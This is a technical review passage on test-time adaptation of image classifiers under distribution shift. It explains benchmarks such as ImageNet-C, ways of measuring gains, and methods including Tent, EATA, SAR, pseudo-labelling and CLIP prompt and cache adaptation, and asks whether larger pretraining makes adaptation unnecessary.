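# Pretraining scale and the benefit of test-time adaptation under distribution shift

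## The question, the test sets and how a gain is measured

An image classifier learns from labelled examples to assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. It tends to do better on new pictures that resemble those examples than on pictures that do not. Suppose a classifier that inspects parts on a production line was trained on sharp, evenly lit photographs. At the plant the light is dimmer, the sensor adds noise and vibration blurs some of the frames, so the classifier begins to mislabel parts that a human inspector would still recognise. This difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on is called distribution shift. It also occurs outside factories. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) mentions quality control alongside autonomous cars and a hospital system that has to read images from a scanner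 its developers never saw.

The plant's engineers have two remedies. They can switch to a larger classifier, pretrained on far more pictures, and run it frozen, meaning without any adaptation during use, in the hope that noise and blur no longer cause errors. Or they can keep their current classifier and adapt it to the pictures coming off the line. This is test-time adaptation (TTA), which means changing a trained model, or the way it forms its predictions, using unlabelled test data during use. The pictures don't come with labels showing which parts were good, so the adaptation can use only the pictures and the model's own predictions.

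Researchers have mostly pursued the two remedies separately. As Rusak and colleagues describe it, the robustness community trains on distorted images or very large datasets and then tests the frozen model, while the domain adaptation community assumes that developers already have unlabelled images from the target setting when they train. TTA drops that assumption. As Xiao and Snoek (2024) describe it in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, developers see no target images during training, and the model is adapted alongside prediction. If frozen models keep improving, adaptation may eventually bring no further gain. Whether that is happening depends on the kind of shift, what "larger" means and how one measures the benefit.

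### Kinds of shift

Xiao and Snoek define a distribution shift as any difference between training and use in the joint distribution $p(x,y)$ of pictures $x$ and their correct labels $y$. Most work on TTA concerns covariate shift, where the distribution of pictures $p(x)$ changes but the correct label for a given picture, $p(y|x)$, does not. For example, blur changes how a picture of a bolt looks, but the correct label is still "bolt". In label shift, the class frequencies $p(y)$ change but each class looks the same as before, as when a worn tool raises the share of cracked parts from one in a hundred to one in five. In concept shift, the pictures stay the same but the labelling rule changes. TTA cannot correct for concept shift because unlabelled data do not show that the rule has changed.

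Covariate shift includes corruptions and natural shifts. A corruption is a synthetic degradation of an image, such as noise, blur or compression, applied at a set severity. A natural shift is a change in real images, such as new photographs, drawings or sketches of the same classes. The most extreme natural shifts are new domains, where the whole visual setting changes. Yu, Sheng and colleagues (2023) study these in *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* using Office-Home, which shows 65 everyday classes as artistic images, clip art, product shots and ordinary photographs. They train a model on one of these domains and test it on another.

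These distinctions matter because results do not carry over from one kind of shift to another. Yu and colleagues tested one of the simplest forms of adaptation, which recomputes a network's normalisation statistics on the incoming batch. It raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, from 18.2% to 31.7% on heavily corrupted images, but worked less well on the new-domain sets. Recent work on CLIP, OpenAI's model that matches images with text, shows the same pattern. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that adaptation added 11.56 points of accuracy on corrupted ImageNet pictures and an average of 3.59 points under natural shifts.

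Frozen models show a similar split, though researchers disagree about its extent. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes often transferred little or not at all to natural ones. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) disputed this in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, having found that performance on synthetic blur tracked performance on 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr. But they also found no method that helped everywhere. When classifiers trained on North American shopfronts were tested on French ones, error rates roughly doubled whatever the training recipe. The two findings are compatible because synthetic blur can be a decent proxy for real blur but a poor one for a change in architecture between countries.

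### What "pretraining scale" covers

Pretraining means training a model on a large, general dataset before anyone chooses its final task. Developers then usually fine-tune the model on labelled examples of that task. CLIP can skip this step and classify a picture by comparing it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". This is called zero-shot classification.

Pretraining scale can mean the size of the dataset or the size of the model, which is counted in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Increasing either makes training longer, but a larger model also needs more computation for every later prediction.

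Released models usually differ in more than one of training data, parameter count and training protocol. Rusak and colleagues tested both a plain ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-L2. The ResNet-50 has 26 million parameters and was trained on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. EfficientNet-L2 has 480 million parameters and was trained on another 300 million images from Google's internal JFT collection as well. It also used a protocol called Noisy Student, in which one model learns from another's labels while its own inputs are distorted. On the standard score for errors on corrupted images, where lower is better, the frozen ResNet-50 gets 76.7 and the frozen EfficientNet-L2 gets 28.3. Comparing these two models can't show how much of the difference comes from the data, the parameters or the protocol.

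A third network in the same study, ResNeXt101, allows a cleaner comparison because its size stays at 88 million parameters. Trained on ImageNet alone, it scores 66.6. With 3.5 billion loosely labelled Instagram pictures added, it scores 51.7. With ImageNet alone and aggressive random distortion of the training images, it scores 44.5. On this test, distorting the training images improved the score more than increasing the amount of data over two thousand times. The same data can also have different effects on different models. Taori and colleagues compared two models trained with the JFT images. Under natural shift, one did 1.1 points better than its accuracy on ordinary pictures would predict, and the other did 0.2 points worse.

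### The test sets

Most of the evidence on corruptions comes from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and applied 15 corruptions at five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of the set. The corruptions fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
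- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Most of the corruptions imitate something that happens to real cameras. Gaussian noise appears in low light, and impulse noise can come from bit errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the corruptions they test with, but this rule is hard to enforce when the training data are billions of pictures from the web.

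The usual summary score is the mean corruption error (mCE). For each corruption $c$, one adds up the model's error rates $E_{s,c}$ over the five severities $s$ and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an early convolutional network. The mCE is the average of the 15 ratios:

$$\mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The result is expressed as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's error makes results on easy and hard corruptions comparable, since fog usually hides an object more than a change of brightness does. It also means that an mCE is not the percentage of pictures a model gets wrong. It can exceed 100, as it does for SqueezeNet, a small network that scores 104.4. Rusak and colleagues note that their best model's mCE of 22.0 corresponds to an error rate of 17.1%.

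Scores labelled "ImageNet-C" are often not comparable between papers. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) gives a plain average error beside the mCE and warns that research groups have used slightly different image pipelines. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) reports mean accuracy over 19 corruptions, the 15 standard ones plus ImageNet-C's four extra ones. Yu and colleagues use only the highest severity, which makes every model look worse.

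Four other sets cover natural shifts, and ImageNet-V2 has the mildest. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) gathered 10,000 new photographs by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. Models that were more accurate on the original set lost slightly less, with each additional point there corresponding to about 1.1 points on the new one. The size of the drop is disputed. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a re-analysis that puts it at 3.6 points after correcting for statistical bias in how the new photographs were chosen.

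ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, embroidery, toys and tattoos. Hendrycks and colleagues searched for them mainly on Flickr, then had paid annotators and graduate students remove the mistakes. The images differ considerably from ImageNet, whose annotators were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings", but much less from Instagram, where people often post drawings. Instagram therefore gives better coverage, meaning that the pretraining data already contain more examples like the shifted test data. If a model does well on ImageNet-R after Instagram pretraining, it may have learned to handle unfamiliar styles, or the styles may already be familiar to it.

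ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 black-and-white sketches for each of the 1,000 classes. In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) collected them by searching for images with "sketch of" followed by the class name, then cleaned the results by hand. They added flipped and rotated copies to classes that had too few images.

Gains on ImageNet-A are harder to interpret than gains on the other test sets. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected unmodified photographs and removed every one that ResNet-50 classified correctly. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs, kept 8,925 after this filter and included 80 in the final set. The full set has 7,500 photographs in 200 classes, and people classify roughly 90% of them correctly. ResNet-50 gets essentially none right, which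 makes it a poor small-model baseline here, because adaptation relies on the model's own predictions and nearly all of them are wrong. When Rusak and colleagues adapted ResNet-50 to ImageNet-A, its accuracy rose from 0% to 0.13%, about the level of chance. A gain of a point or two by a larger model on this set is therefore not evidence that adaptation works better at scale.

Work on image-text models also uses more specialised test sets. In *The Illusion of Progress?*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) use ten sets that they call fine-grained, covering general objects, pet breeds, car models, flowers, food, aircraft, scenes, textures, satellite images and human actions. The smallest has 1,692 test images and the largest 30,300. A frozen, mid-sized version of CLIP correctly classifies 94% of the general objects, 42% of the satellite images and 24% of the aircraft. None of these sets has an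 unshifted version for comparison, so researchers can measure whether adaptation raises accuracy, but not how much accuracy was lost to a shift.

### Three ways to state a gain

Let $e_0$ be the frozen model's error rate on the shifted pictures, $e_1$ its error rate after adaptation, and $e_{\text{clean}}$ its error rate on ordinary pictures. The literature reports the benefit of adaptation in three ways:

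- Absolute gain is $e_0 - e_1$, in percentage points.
- Relative error reduction is $(e_0 - e_1)/e_0$, the share of the frozen model's errors that adaptation removes.
- Gap recovered is $(e_0 - e_1)/(e_0 - e_{\text{clean}})$, the share of the accuracy lost to the shift that adaptation restores.

An invented example shows how much the measures of gain can differ. Suppose adaptation cuts a small model's error from 60% to 45% and a large model's from 20% to 15%, and that their errors on clean pictures are 25% and 10%, respectively.

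| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Error on clean pictures | 25% | 10% |
| Error under shift, frozen | 60% | 20% |
| Error under shift, adapted | 45% | 15% |
| Absolute gain | 15 points | 5 points |
| Relative error reduction | 25% | 25% |
| Gap recovered | 43% | 50% |

Depending on how it is measured, the gain in these numbers has shrunk to a third, stayed the same or risen slightly. The absolute gain matters most to the plant, which pays for each mislabelled part. The share of errors removed is a better test of whether the mechanism of adaptation still works in a large model, because a model with few errors has few to remove. Taori and colleagues make a related point about frozen models. A model that falls from 90% accuracy on ordinary pictures to 76% on the shifted test still beats one that falls from 80% to 75%, but it loses 14 points to the shift rather than 5. Accuracy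 on ordinary pictures therefore confounds the comparison unless one controls for it.

The two ratios also have weaknesses. Relative error reduction counts every error in its denominator, including errors unrelated to the shift and errors caused by wrong labels. ImageNet has enough wrong labels that researchers re-annotated its validation set. If wrong labels account for 5 of the large model's 20 points of error, adaptation has removed a third of the fixable errors, but the ratio is only a quarter. Gap recovered becomes erratic when the gap is small. If the large model's clean error were 18%, it would have "recovered" 250% of a two-point loss. Gap recovered also can't be computed by subtracting clean error from an mCE, because the two are on different scales.

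### Three claims that need different evidence

The claim that scale makes adaptation unnecessary can mean several things, the mildest being that scale shrinks the gain from adaptation. In the invented example, the gain shrinks in percentage points but not as a share of errors, so the claim is incomplete without a stated measure. Testing it requires a series of models that differ only in dataset size, or only in parameter count, with the same adaptation method and test set. Comparing ResNet-50 with EfficientNet-L2 would not test it, because too much else changes between them.

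A much stronger claim is that scale brings the gain to zero, and a series of shrinking gains does not establish it. If adaptation always removed a quarter of the errors, a model with 5% error would still gain 1.25 points, and the gain would reach zero only when the errors did. Even a measured gain near zero could mean either that the shift did little damage or that the method failed to repair it. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested one family of methods on three models that answer questions about images. Corruption lowered the models' scores by 8.1, 12.3 and 10.4 points, and the better variant recovered only 12%, 9% and 15% of those losses, an average gain of 1.0 to 1.6 points. Increased brightness lowered scores by only 0.9 to 4.0 points, so there was little to recover. A small gain supports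 the claim that scale has made adaptation unnecessary only if the loss was also small; after a large loss, it shows only that the tested methods failed.

The remaining claim is that a frozen large model beats an adapted small one. In the example, the frozen large model has 20% error and the adapted small one has 45%, but adaptation would still cut the large model's error to 15%. This claim can therefore be true while the claim of zero gain is false. Testing it requires comparing a frozen large model with an adapted small one, including the compute each uses. Sheng and colleagues timed one version of CLIP at 70.5 seconds per thousand ImageNet pictures when frozen. It took 441.5 seconds with an adaptation method that tunes the text prompt afresh for every picture, and 73.9 seconds with one that only keeps a cache of earlier pictures. A frozen model several times larger could still be faster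 than the small model with prompt tuning, but its only advantage over the small model with the cache method would be accuracy.

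## How models are adapted at test time

Without labels, an adaptation method has to take its signal from the statistics of the incoming pictures, the model's own predictions, a side task that generates its own labels, or stored training examples. Xiao and Snoek sort more than 400 papers by the part of the system that changes, such as the parameters, the normalisation or the prompt. For the question of scale, the signal a method uses matters at least as much as the part it changes, because methods that learn from the model's predictions depend on how good those predictions already are, while methods that only recompute statistics don't use them.

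### Recomputing normalisation statistics

ResNet-50 and many other convolutional networks contain batch-normalisation (BN) layers. Inside such a network, a picture becomes a long list of features, numbers that might measure the strength of an edge or a texture. A BN layer rescales each feature $x$ in two steps:

$$\hat{x}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2}},\qquad y=\gamma\hat{x}+\beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the feature's mean and variance, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and a shift that the network learned in training. During training, the layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from the current batch of pictures. A frozen model instead uses averages stored from the training set, which may no longer fit the test data under a distribution shift.

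BN adaptation replaces the stored mean and variance with those of the test pictures. Suppose a feature had mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in training, and the dim light at the plant halves every value. A part that would have a value of 3 in a well-lit picture now has a value of 1.5. With the stored statistics, the layer computes (1.5 − 2)/1 = −0.5, which makes the part look below average. The dim pictures have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, so the new statistics give (1.5 − 1)/0.5 = 1, the same result as for the well-lit picture. The calculation uses neither gradients nor the model's predictions.

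A handful of test pictures gives only a noisy estimate. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, therefore mix the training statistics (subscript $s$) with those of $n$ test pictures (subscript $t$):

$$w=\frac{n}{N+n},\qquad \bar{\mu}=(1-w)\,\mu_s+w\,\mu_t,\qquad \bar{\sigma}^2=(1-w)\,\sigma_s^2+w\,\sigma_t^2$$

Here $w$ is the weight of the test pictures. The engineer chooses $N$, the number of pictures the training statistics count as. Setting $N$ to zero discards those statistics, and a very large value gives the frozen model. At $N=16$, a single test picture contributes one seventeenth of the mix and a batch of eight contributes a third. Schneider and colleagues suggest values between 8 and 128 when fewer than 32 test pictures are available. With $N=0$, ResNet-50 needed about eight test pictures to beat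 the frozen model.

The correction is complete only if the shift changes just the mean and variance of the features. If motion blur erases a hairline crack, rescaling can't restore it. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) adds three practical conditions: the batch must be large enough, contain only one kind of shift, and have reasonably balanced classes. If nine in ten pictures in a batch show cracked parts, the batch mean reflects the cracks, and subtracting it removes some of the evidence of them.

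BN adaptation also requires a network with BN layers. Many large image models are vision transformers, which use layer normalisation instead. Layer normalisation computes its statistics separately for each image, so it has no stored values to replace. BN adaptation therefore can't be used on many of the largest models.

### Minimising entropy

Entropy minimisation also trains a small part of the network on the test pictures. The best-known version is Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) introduced in a paper of the same name. Its loss is the entropy of the prediction,

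$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln C$, when $C$ classes share it equally. Lowering it makes the model more confident.

For each batch, Tent recomputes the normalisation statistics, makes its predictions, and then takes one gradient step on the scales $\gamma$ and shifts $\beta$ to lower their entropy, so the step affects only later batches. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the parameters, and all other weights stay fixed. Wang and colleagues limit the update in this way because the weights are the only information about the training data still available, and larger changes could make the model diverge from what it learned.

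Tent works on an already trained model if the model outputs probabilities and is differentiable. The method also relies on confident predictions being right more often than less confident ones. Wang and colleagues found this pattern on corrupted images from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes.

The arithmetic of one step shows how much rests on that pattern. Suppose the model gives 0.7 to the first of two classes and 0.3 to the second. Let $d$ be the difference between the two classes' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Then $p=1/(1+e^{-d})$ is the probability of the first class, and $p=0.7$ corresponds to $d=0.847$. The slope of the entropy is

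$$\frac{dH}{dd}=-d\,p(1-p)=-0.847\times0.7\times0.3=-0.178.$$

Gradient descent moves against the slope. With a learning rate of 1 applied directly to $d$, it raises $d$ to 1.025 and $p$ to 0.736. (Tent reaches $d$ only indirectly, through the scales and shifts.) The effect on the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, depends on which class is correct:

| | Before the step | After the step |
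|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first class | 0.700 | 0.736 |
| Entropy | 0.611 | 0.577 |
| Log loss if the first class is right | 0.357 | 0.307 |
| Log loss if the second class is right | 1.204 | 1.332 |

The step is the same whether the first class is right or wrong, because entropy does not depend on the correct label. The step improves the log loss by 0.050 when the first class is right and worsens it by 0.128 when the first class is wrong. Over many such pictures, the average log loss improves only if the first class is right more than about 72% of the time. A perfectly calibrated model, for which a confidence of 0.7 means being right 70% of the time, would therefore get slightly worse. On this measure, entropy minimisation helps only if the model is underconfident.

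The step doesn't change this picture's label, so any gain in accuracy has to come from other pictures, through the parameters they share. Suppose the model gives a second picture a probability of 0.48 for the first class, and the two pictures share one adjustable shift in $d$. The first picture moves this shift up by 0.178. The second moves it down by only about a ninth as much, because the slope is close to zero near 0.5. After the combined step, the second picture's probability is 0.52 and its label flips. The model's more confident prediction on the first picture has then corrected an error if the second picture belongs to the first class, and caused a new error otherwise.

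### Collapse and how to prevent it

The same process can continue until the model assigns every picture to one class, an outcome called collapse. Each picture that flips to the first class adds to the push in that direction, and the loss doesn't prevent this, since a model that assigns every picture to one class with certainty has zero entropy. Wang and colleagues optimise over whole batches because a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to give all the probability to the class that already leads. Collapse is still possible with batches.

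Niu and colleagues (2023) observed this collapse in a ResNet-50 on pictures with Gaussian noise. The network used group normalisation, which, like layer normalisation, doesn't depend on the batch. They found that such networks were more stable under adaptation than those with batch normalisation layers, but could still collapse. Adaptation worked at severity 3 of the five ImageNet-C levels, but at severity 5 the network gradually came to assign all pictures to the same class. The gradients grew suddenly as the collapse began, then shrank almost to zero because hardly any entropy remained.

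The usual protection is to leave out the pictures most likely to mislead. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, adapted a ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 27.6% on different subsets of noisy pictures. Low-entropy pictures contributed most of the benefit, and adding those with very high entropy made the result worse. Their method, EATA, gives each picture $x$ with entropy $E(x)$ a weight

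$$S(x)=e^{E_0-E(x)}\quad\text{if }E(x)<E_0,\qquad S(x)=0\ \text{otherwise},$$

where $E_0$ is a threshold set in advance. In the two-class example, entropy can be at most 0.693, so the 0.7 prediction is close to the maximum. A threshold at half the maximum would exclude it and admit only predictions with a confidence above 0.89.

EATA also skips pictures whose predictions closely resemble the running average of earlier ones, since they would produce much the same gradient. This saves computation. A further term in the loss penalises changes to parameters that matter for ordinary pictures:

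$$\mathcal{R}=\sum_i\omega_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^{o})^2$$

Here $\theta_i^{o}$ is a parameter's original value and $\omega_i$ is its estimated importance. Estimating the importances requires a small set of unlabelled images from the original distribution, which Tent doesn't need.

SAR, the method from the 2023 paper, uses an entropy filter too, but some of the pictures that pass it still produce large gradients. SAR therefore looks for parameters at which the entropy stays low even after a small disturbance $\epsilon$ of size up to $\rho$:

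$$\min_{\Theta}\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}E(x;\Theta+\epsilon)$$

SAR first moves the parameters a short way in the direction that raises entropy most, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. The loss is then flat in the surrounding region, so a bad update does less damage. As a last resort, SAR restores the original parameters when the running average of the entropy falls too low. An extended version, which *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) calls SAR², also regularises the features to keep them from collapsing.

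None of these filters can detect a confident mistake. If the model classifies a cracked part as sound with a probability of 0.98, the prediction has low entropy, so it passes the filter and gets a high weight in EATA.

### Pseudo-labels

A pseudo-label is a model's own prediction used as if it were the true label. In Rusak and colleagues' description, one copy of the model, the teacher, labels the test images, and another copy, the student, trains on those labels. From time to time, the student's weights replace the teacher's. A hard pseudo-label names only the most probable class, whereas a soft one keeps the probabilities of all classes. Entropy minimisation is the special case of soft labels in which the teacher is always identical to the student.

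When a hard pseudo-label is trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the student's probability for that label, the push on the labelled class's logit is $1-p$. In the two-class example, the first class gets a push of 0.3, compared with 0.178 from entropy. At a 50–50 prediction, a hard label gives a push of 0.5, while entropy gives none. Hard labels therefore act most strongly on the pictures the model is least certain about, and many of those labels will be wrong. One can discard labels below a confidence threshold, but Rusak and colleagues note that this can throw away much of the data.

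Their alternative keeps the pictures and changes the loss to one that tolerates wrong labels:

$$\ell_q=\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q},\qquad 0<q\le1$$

For small $q$, $p^q=e^{q\ln p}\approx1+q\ln p$, so the loss approaches the cross-entropy $-\ln p$. At $q=1$ it is $1-p$, which corresponds to mean absolute error. The push on the labelled class's logit is $p^{\,q}(1-p)$. If the student gives one pseudo-label a probability of 0.7 and another only 0.1, the pushes near $q=0$ are 0.3 and 0.9, so the doubtful label counts three times as much. At $q=1$ they are 0.21 and 0.09, so the doubtful label counts less than half as much. However, this also slows learning from doubtful labels that happen to be correct, so an intermediate $q$ can be better.

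Rusak and colleagues call this robust pseudo-labelling. Like Tent, it usually changes only the scales and shifts after the BN layers. For large models, they found that adapting only these worked better than adapting every parameter. The method assumes that the teacher is right often enough for its correct labels to outweigh its errors, but it doesn't require the model to have had any special training.

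### Test-time training with a second task

A model can also learn from test images without using its own predictions, by training on another task whose answers are known. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) rotate each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and train the network to predict the angle. The program chooses the angle, so it knows the correct answer even when the image has no label.

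Their network has the shape of a Y. The lower layers, with parameters $\theta_e$, serve both tasks, and above them one branch classifies the object ($\theta_m$) while the other identifies the rotation ($\theta_s$). Training minimises the sum of the two losses on labelled training pictures. When a test picture $x$ arrives, only the rotation loss $\ell_s$ is available, and the method uses it to adjust the shared layers:

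$$\theta_e^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta_e}\ \ell_s(x;\theta_s,\theta_e)$$

The standard version adjusts the features with ten gradient steps on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the single image. The classification branch then predicts from the adjusted features.

The method assumes that features which become better for detecting rotation also become better for recognising objects. Sun and colleagues formalise this condition in terms of gradients. The assumption fails when objects have no usual orientation. In Sun and colleagues' tests on video frames, test-time training improved accuracy on dogs and ships but not on aeroplanes, which appear at many angles. A round washer at the plant looks the same however it is turned, so the model could learn nothing from predicting its rotation.

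The larger obstacle is that the rotation branch must be included from the start of training. An engineer can apply Tent to a downloaded model, but only the developer, or someone able to repeat the training, can add the rotation task. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) replaces rotation with reconstructing hidden parts of the picture, a task that makes sense for washers too. The paper also describes the more common practice of widening the training data in the hope that they will include the test distribution.

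### Prompts, caches and votes for CLIP

CLIP matches a picture with the class phrases by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers that its image and text encoders produce. This gives adaptation methods more places to intervene. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the methods into those that update parameters, those that update a memory outside the model, and those that update nothing and only combine predictions differently.

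*Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (Shu, Nie and colleagues, 2022) introduces test-time prompt tuning (TPT), which updates the embeddings of the words "a photo of a" before every class name. Shu and colleagues leave CLIP's own parameters unchanged because fine-tuning its encoders can destroy the general robustness from pretraining.

TPT's loss builds on MEMO, an earlier method by Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021) for ordinary classifiers. MEMO makes several altered copies, or views, of a single picture, averages the predictions for them, and minimises the entropy of this average. The entropy of the average is low only when the predictions are confident and agree with each other. If one view gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives 0.1 and 0.9, each has a low entropy of 0.325, but their average is 50–50 and has the maximum entropy of 0.693.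 MEMO changes all the model's parameters, whereas TPT changes only the prompt.

TPT also drops the views that are too uncertain, since a random crop may have cut off the object. Of $N$ views, it keeps the share $\rho$ with the lowest entropy and averages their predictions $p_i$:

$$\tilde{p}(y)=\frac{1}{\rho N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[H(p_i)\le\tau]\;p_i(y)$$

The threshold $\tau$ varies by picture so that a fraction $\rho$ of the views remains. If $N$ is 64 and $\rho$ is 0.1, six views remain. One gradient step then changes the prompt to lower the entropy of $\tilde{p}$, and CLIP classifies the original picture with the new prompt. This method needs only a single picture rather than a batch, but it requires an image-text model and a backward pass through the text encoder for every picture.

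A training-free dynamic adapter (TDA) avoids backward passes by remembering earlier pictures. Karmanov, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, keep two caches. The positive cache holds the embeddings of a few confidently classified pictures per class, along with their pseudo-labels. Once a class is full, a new picture gets in only if its prediction has lower entropy than the most uncertain one stored, which it replaces. The negative cache collects moderately uncertain pictures and marks classes that the model may be confusing. The final scores combine CLIP's own with both caches, in the notation of *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2026):

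$$\text{scores}=fW^{\top}+A(fQ_p^{\top})L_p-A(fQ_n^{\top})L_n$$

Here $f$ is the new picture's embedding, $W$ holds the class phrases, $Q_p$ and $Q_n$ hold the stored embeddings, and $L_p$ and $L_n$ hold their positive and negative labels. The function $A(z)=\alpha e^{-\beta(1-z)}$ turns similarity into weight and has its own settings, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the shift in a BN layer). At $\beta=5$, a stored picture with a similarity of 0.9 counts about seven times as much as one with 0.5. A new picture of a cracked bolt gains support for "cracked" from pictures of similar bolts that CLIP has already classified with confidence.

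TDA relies on CLIP placing pictures of the same class close together even under the shift, and on the stored labels being mostly right. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that wrong or missing cache entries weaken later predictions, and replaces the cache with a running summary for each class.

Perhaps the simplest method came out of an analysis of TPT. In *Frustratingly Easy Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, Farina, Franchi and colleagues (2024) found that minimising the entropy of the averaged prediction mostly raises the probability of the leading class and rarely changes which class leads. One might as well skip the gradient step and use the average. However, they also found that CLIP is overconfident on altered views, so a single view can dominate the average. For example, if two views give "cracked" 0.6 and a third gives "sound"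 0.95, the average favours "sound" with 0.58, although most of the views favour "cracked".

Their method, ZERO, sets the softmax temperature to zero, which gives each view's top class a probability of 1, so the average becomes a vote among the confident views. Nothing in the model changes, and only the image encoder has to run on the extra views. In the terms of *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ZERO is closer to test-time scaling, which spends more computation on a prediction, than to learning from test data.

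Voting has the same weakness as an entropy step. If three views were independent and each had a 30% chance of being wrong on a two-class problem, the majority would be wrong 21.6% of the time. With a 60% chance, the majority would be wrong 64.8% of the time, which is worse than a single view. Views of the same picture aren't independent, so the actual benefit at 30% would be smaller.

### Training on retrieved neighbours

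The name "test-time training" also covers a method that uses real labels. Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *Specialization after Generalization*, take a test picture, find the 50 training pictures with the most similar CLIP embeddings, and train a classifier on just those 50 with their correct labels. Only the last layer $W$ changes:

$$W_{x^*}=\arg\min_{W}\ \frac{1}{50}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_{x^*}}\mathcal{L}\big(W\Psi(x),y\big)$$

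Here $\mathcal{D}_{x^*}$ is the set of neighbours of the test picture $x^*$, $\Psi(x)$ is the embedding of picture $x$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss. The test picture determines which examples the classifier trains on, but the classifier doesn't train on its predicted label for that picture, so a wrong prediction can't reinforce itself.

*Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models* (2023) does the same with text. For each test passage, it retrieves similar passages from a huge database and fine-tunes the language model on them before prediction. The text itself is the label, since the model learns to predict each next word. A replication, *Reproducibility Report* (2025), cut the number of neighbours from 50 to 20 to save time and trained on them in order, starting with the nearest.

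This approach falls outside TTA in the narrow sense because it requires keeping the training data and searching them for every prediction. Hübotter and colleagues also use it for a different purpose, which is to improve predictions on test data that resemble the training data rather than to correct for a shift. They argue that an underparameterised model, one too small to fit the whole data distribution well, can still do better on one small region at a time. Under a shift, the method would depend on whether the embeddings still lead to the right neighbours. If sensor noise makes a cracked bolt resemble a textured but sound one, the model will be adapted on correctly labelled images of the wrong kind of bolt.

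### Resetting or carrying updates forward

Methods also differ in whether they keep their changes to the model after each prediction. Episodic adaptation restores the original model after every image or batch, as MEMO, TPT and the standard version of rotation training do. Continual adaptation keeps the changes and builds on them, as Tent, EATA and SAR normally do.

Resetting the model after each picture prevents a misleading picture from affecting later predictions, and it means the order of the pictures doesn't matter. However, the model gains nothing from the thousands of similar pictures it has already processed. Sun and colleagues also tested a continual version of rotation training, which takes one gradient step per picture instead of ten. On corrupted ImageNet pictures, its accuracy was still rising towards the end of a stream of 50,000. It also coped with noise that gradually grew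 stronger, roughly like the noise from a slowly failing sensor.

Collapse becomes dangerous when a model is updated continually, because errors accumulate along with useful changes. Huang and colleagues found that even CLIP collapsed under continual parameter updates without safeguards such as periodic resets. A second risk is forgetting, where a model that has adapted to dim pictures may do worse on normally lit ones. EATA penalizes parameter changes to prevent this loss. TDA occupies a middle position because its memory grows from picture to picture while the model stays fixed, so emptying its caches undoes all the adaptation.

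Some experiments use an offline protocol, in which the model adapts on the whole test set, sometimes in several passes, before making its final predictions. A factory that has to accept or reject each part within a second can't do that. For Tent on ImageNet-C, the offline protocol lowered the error from 44.0% to 42.3%, so small and large models have to be compared under the same protocol.

### What a better starting model changes

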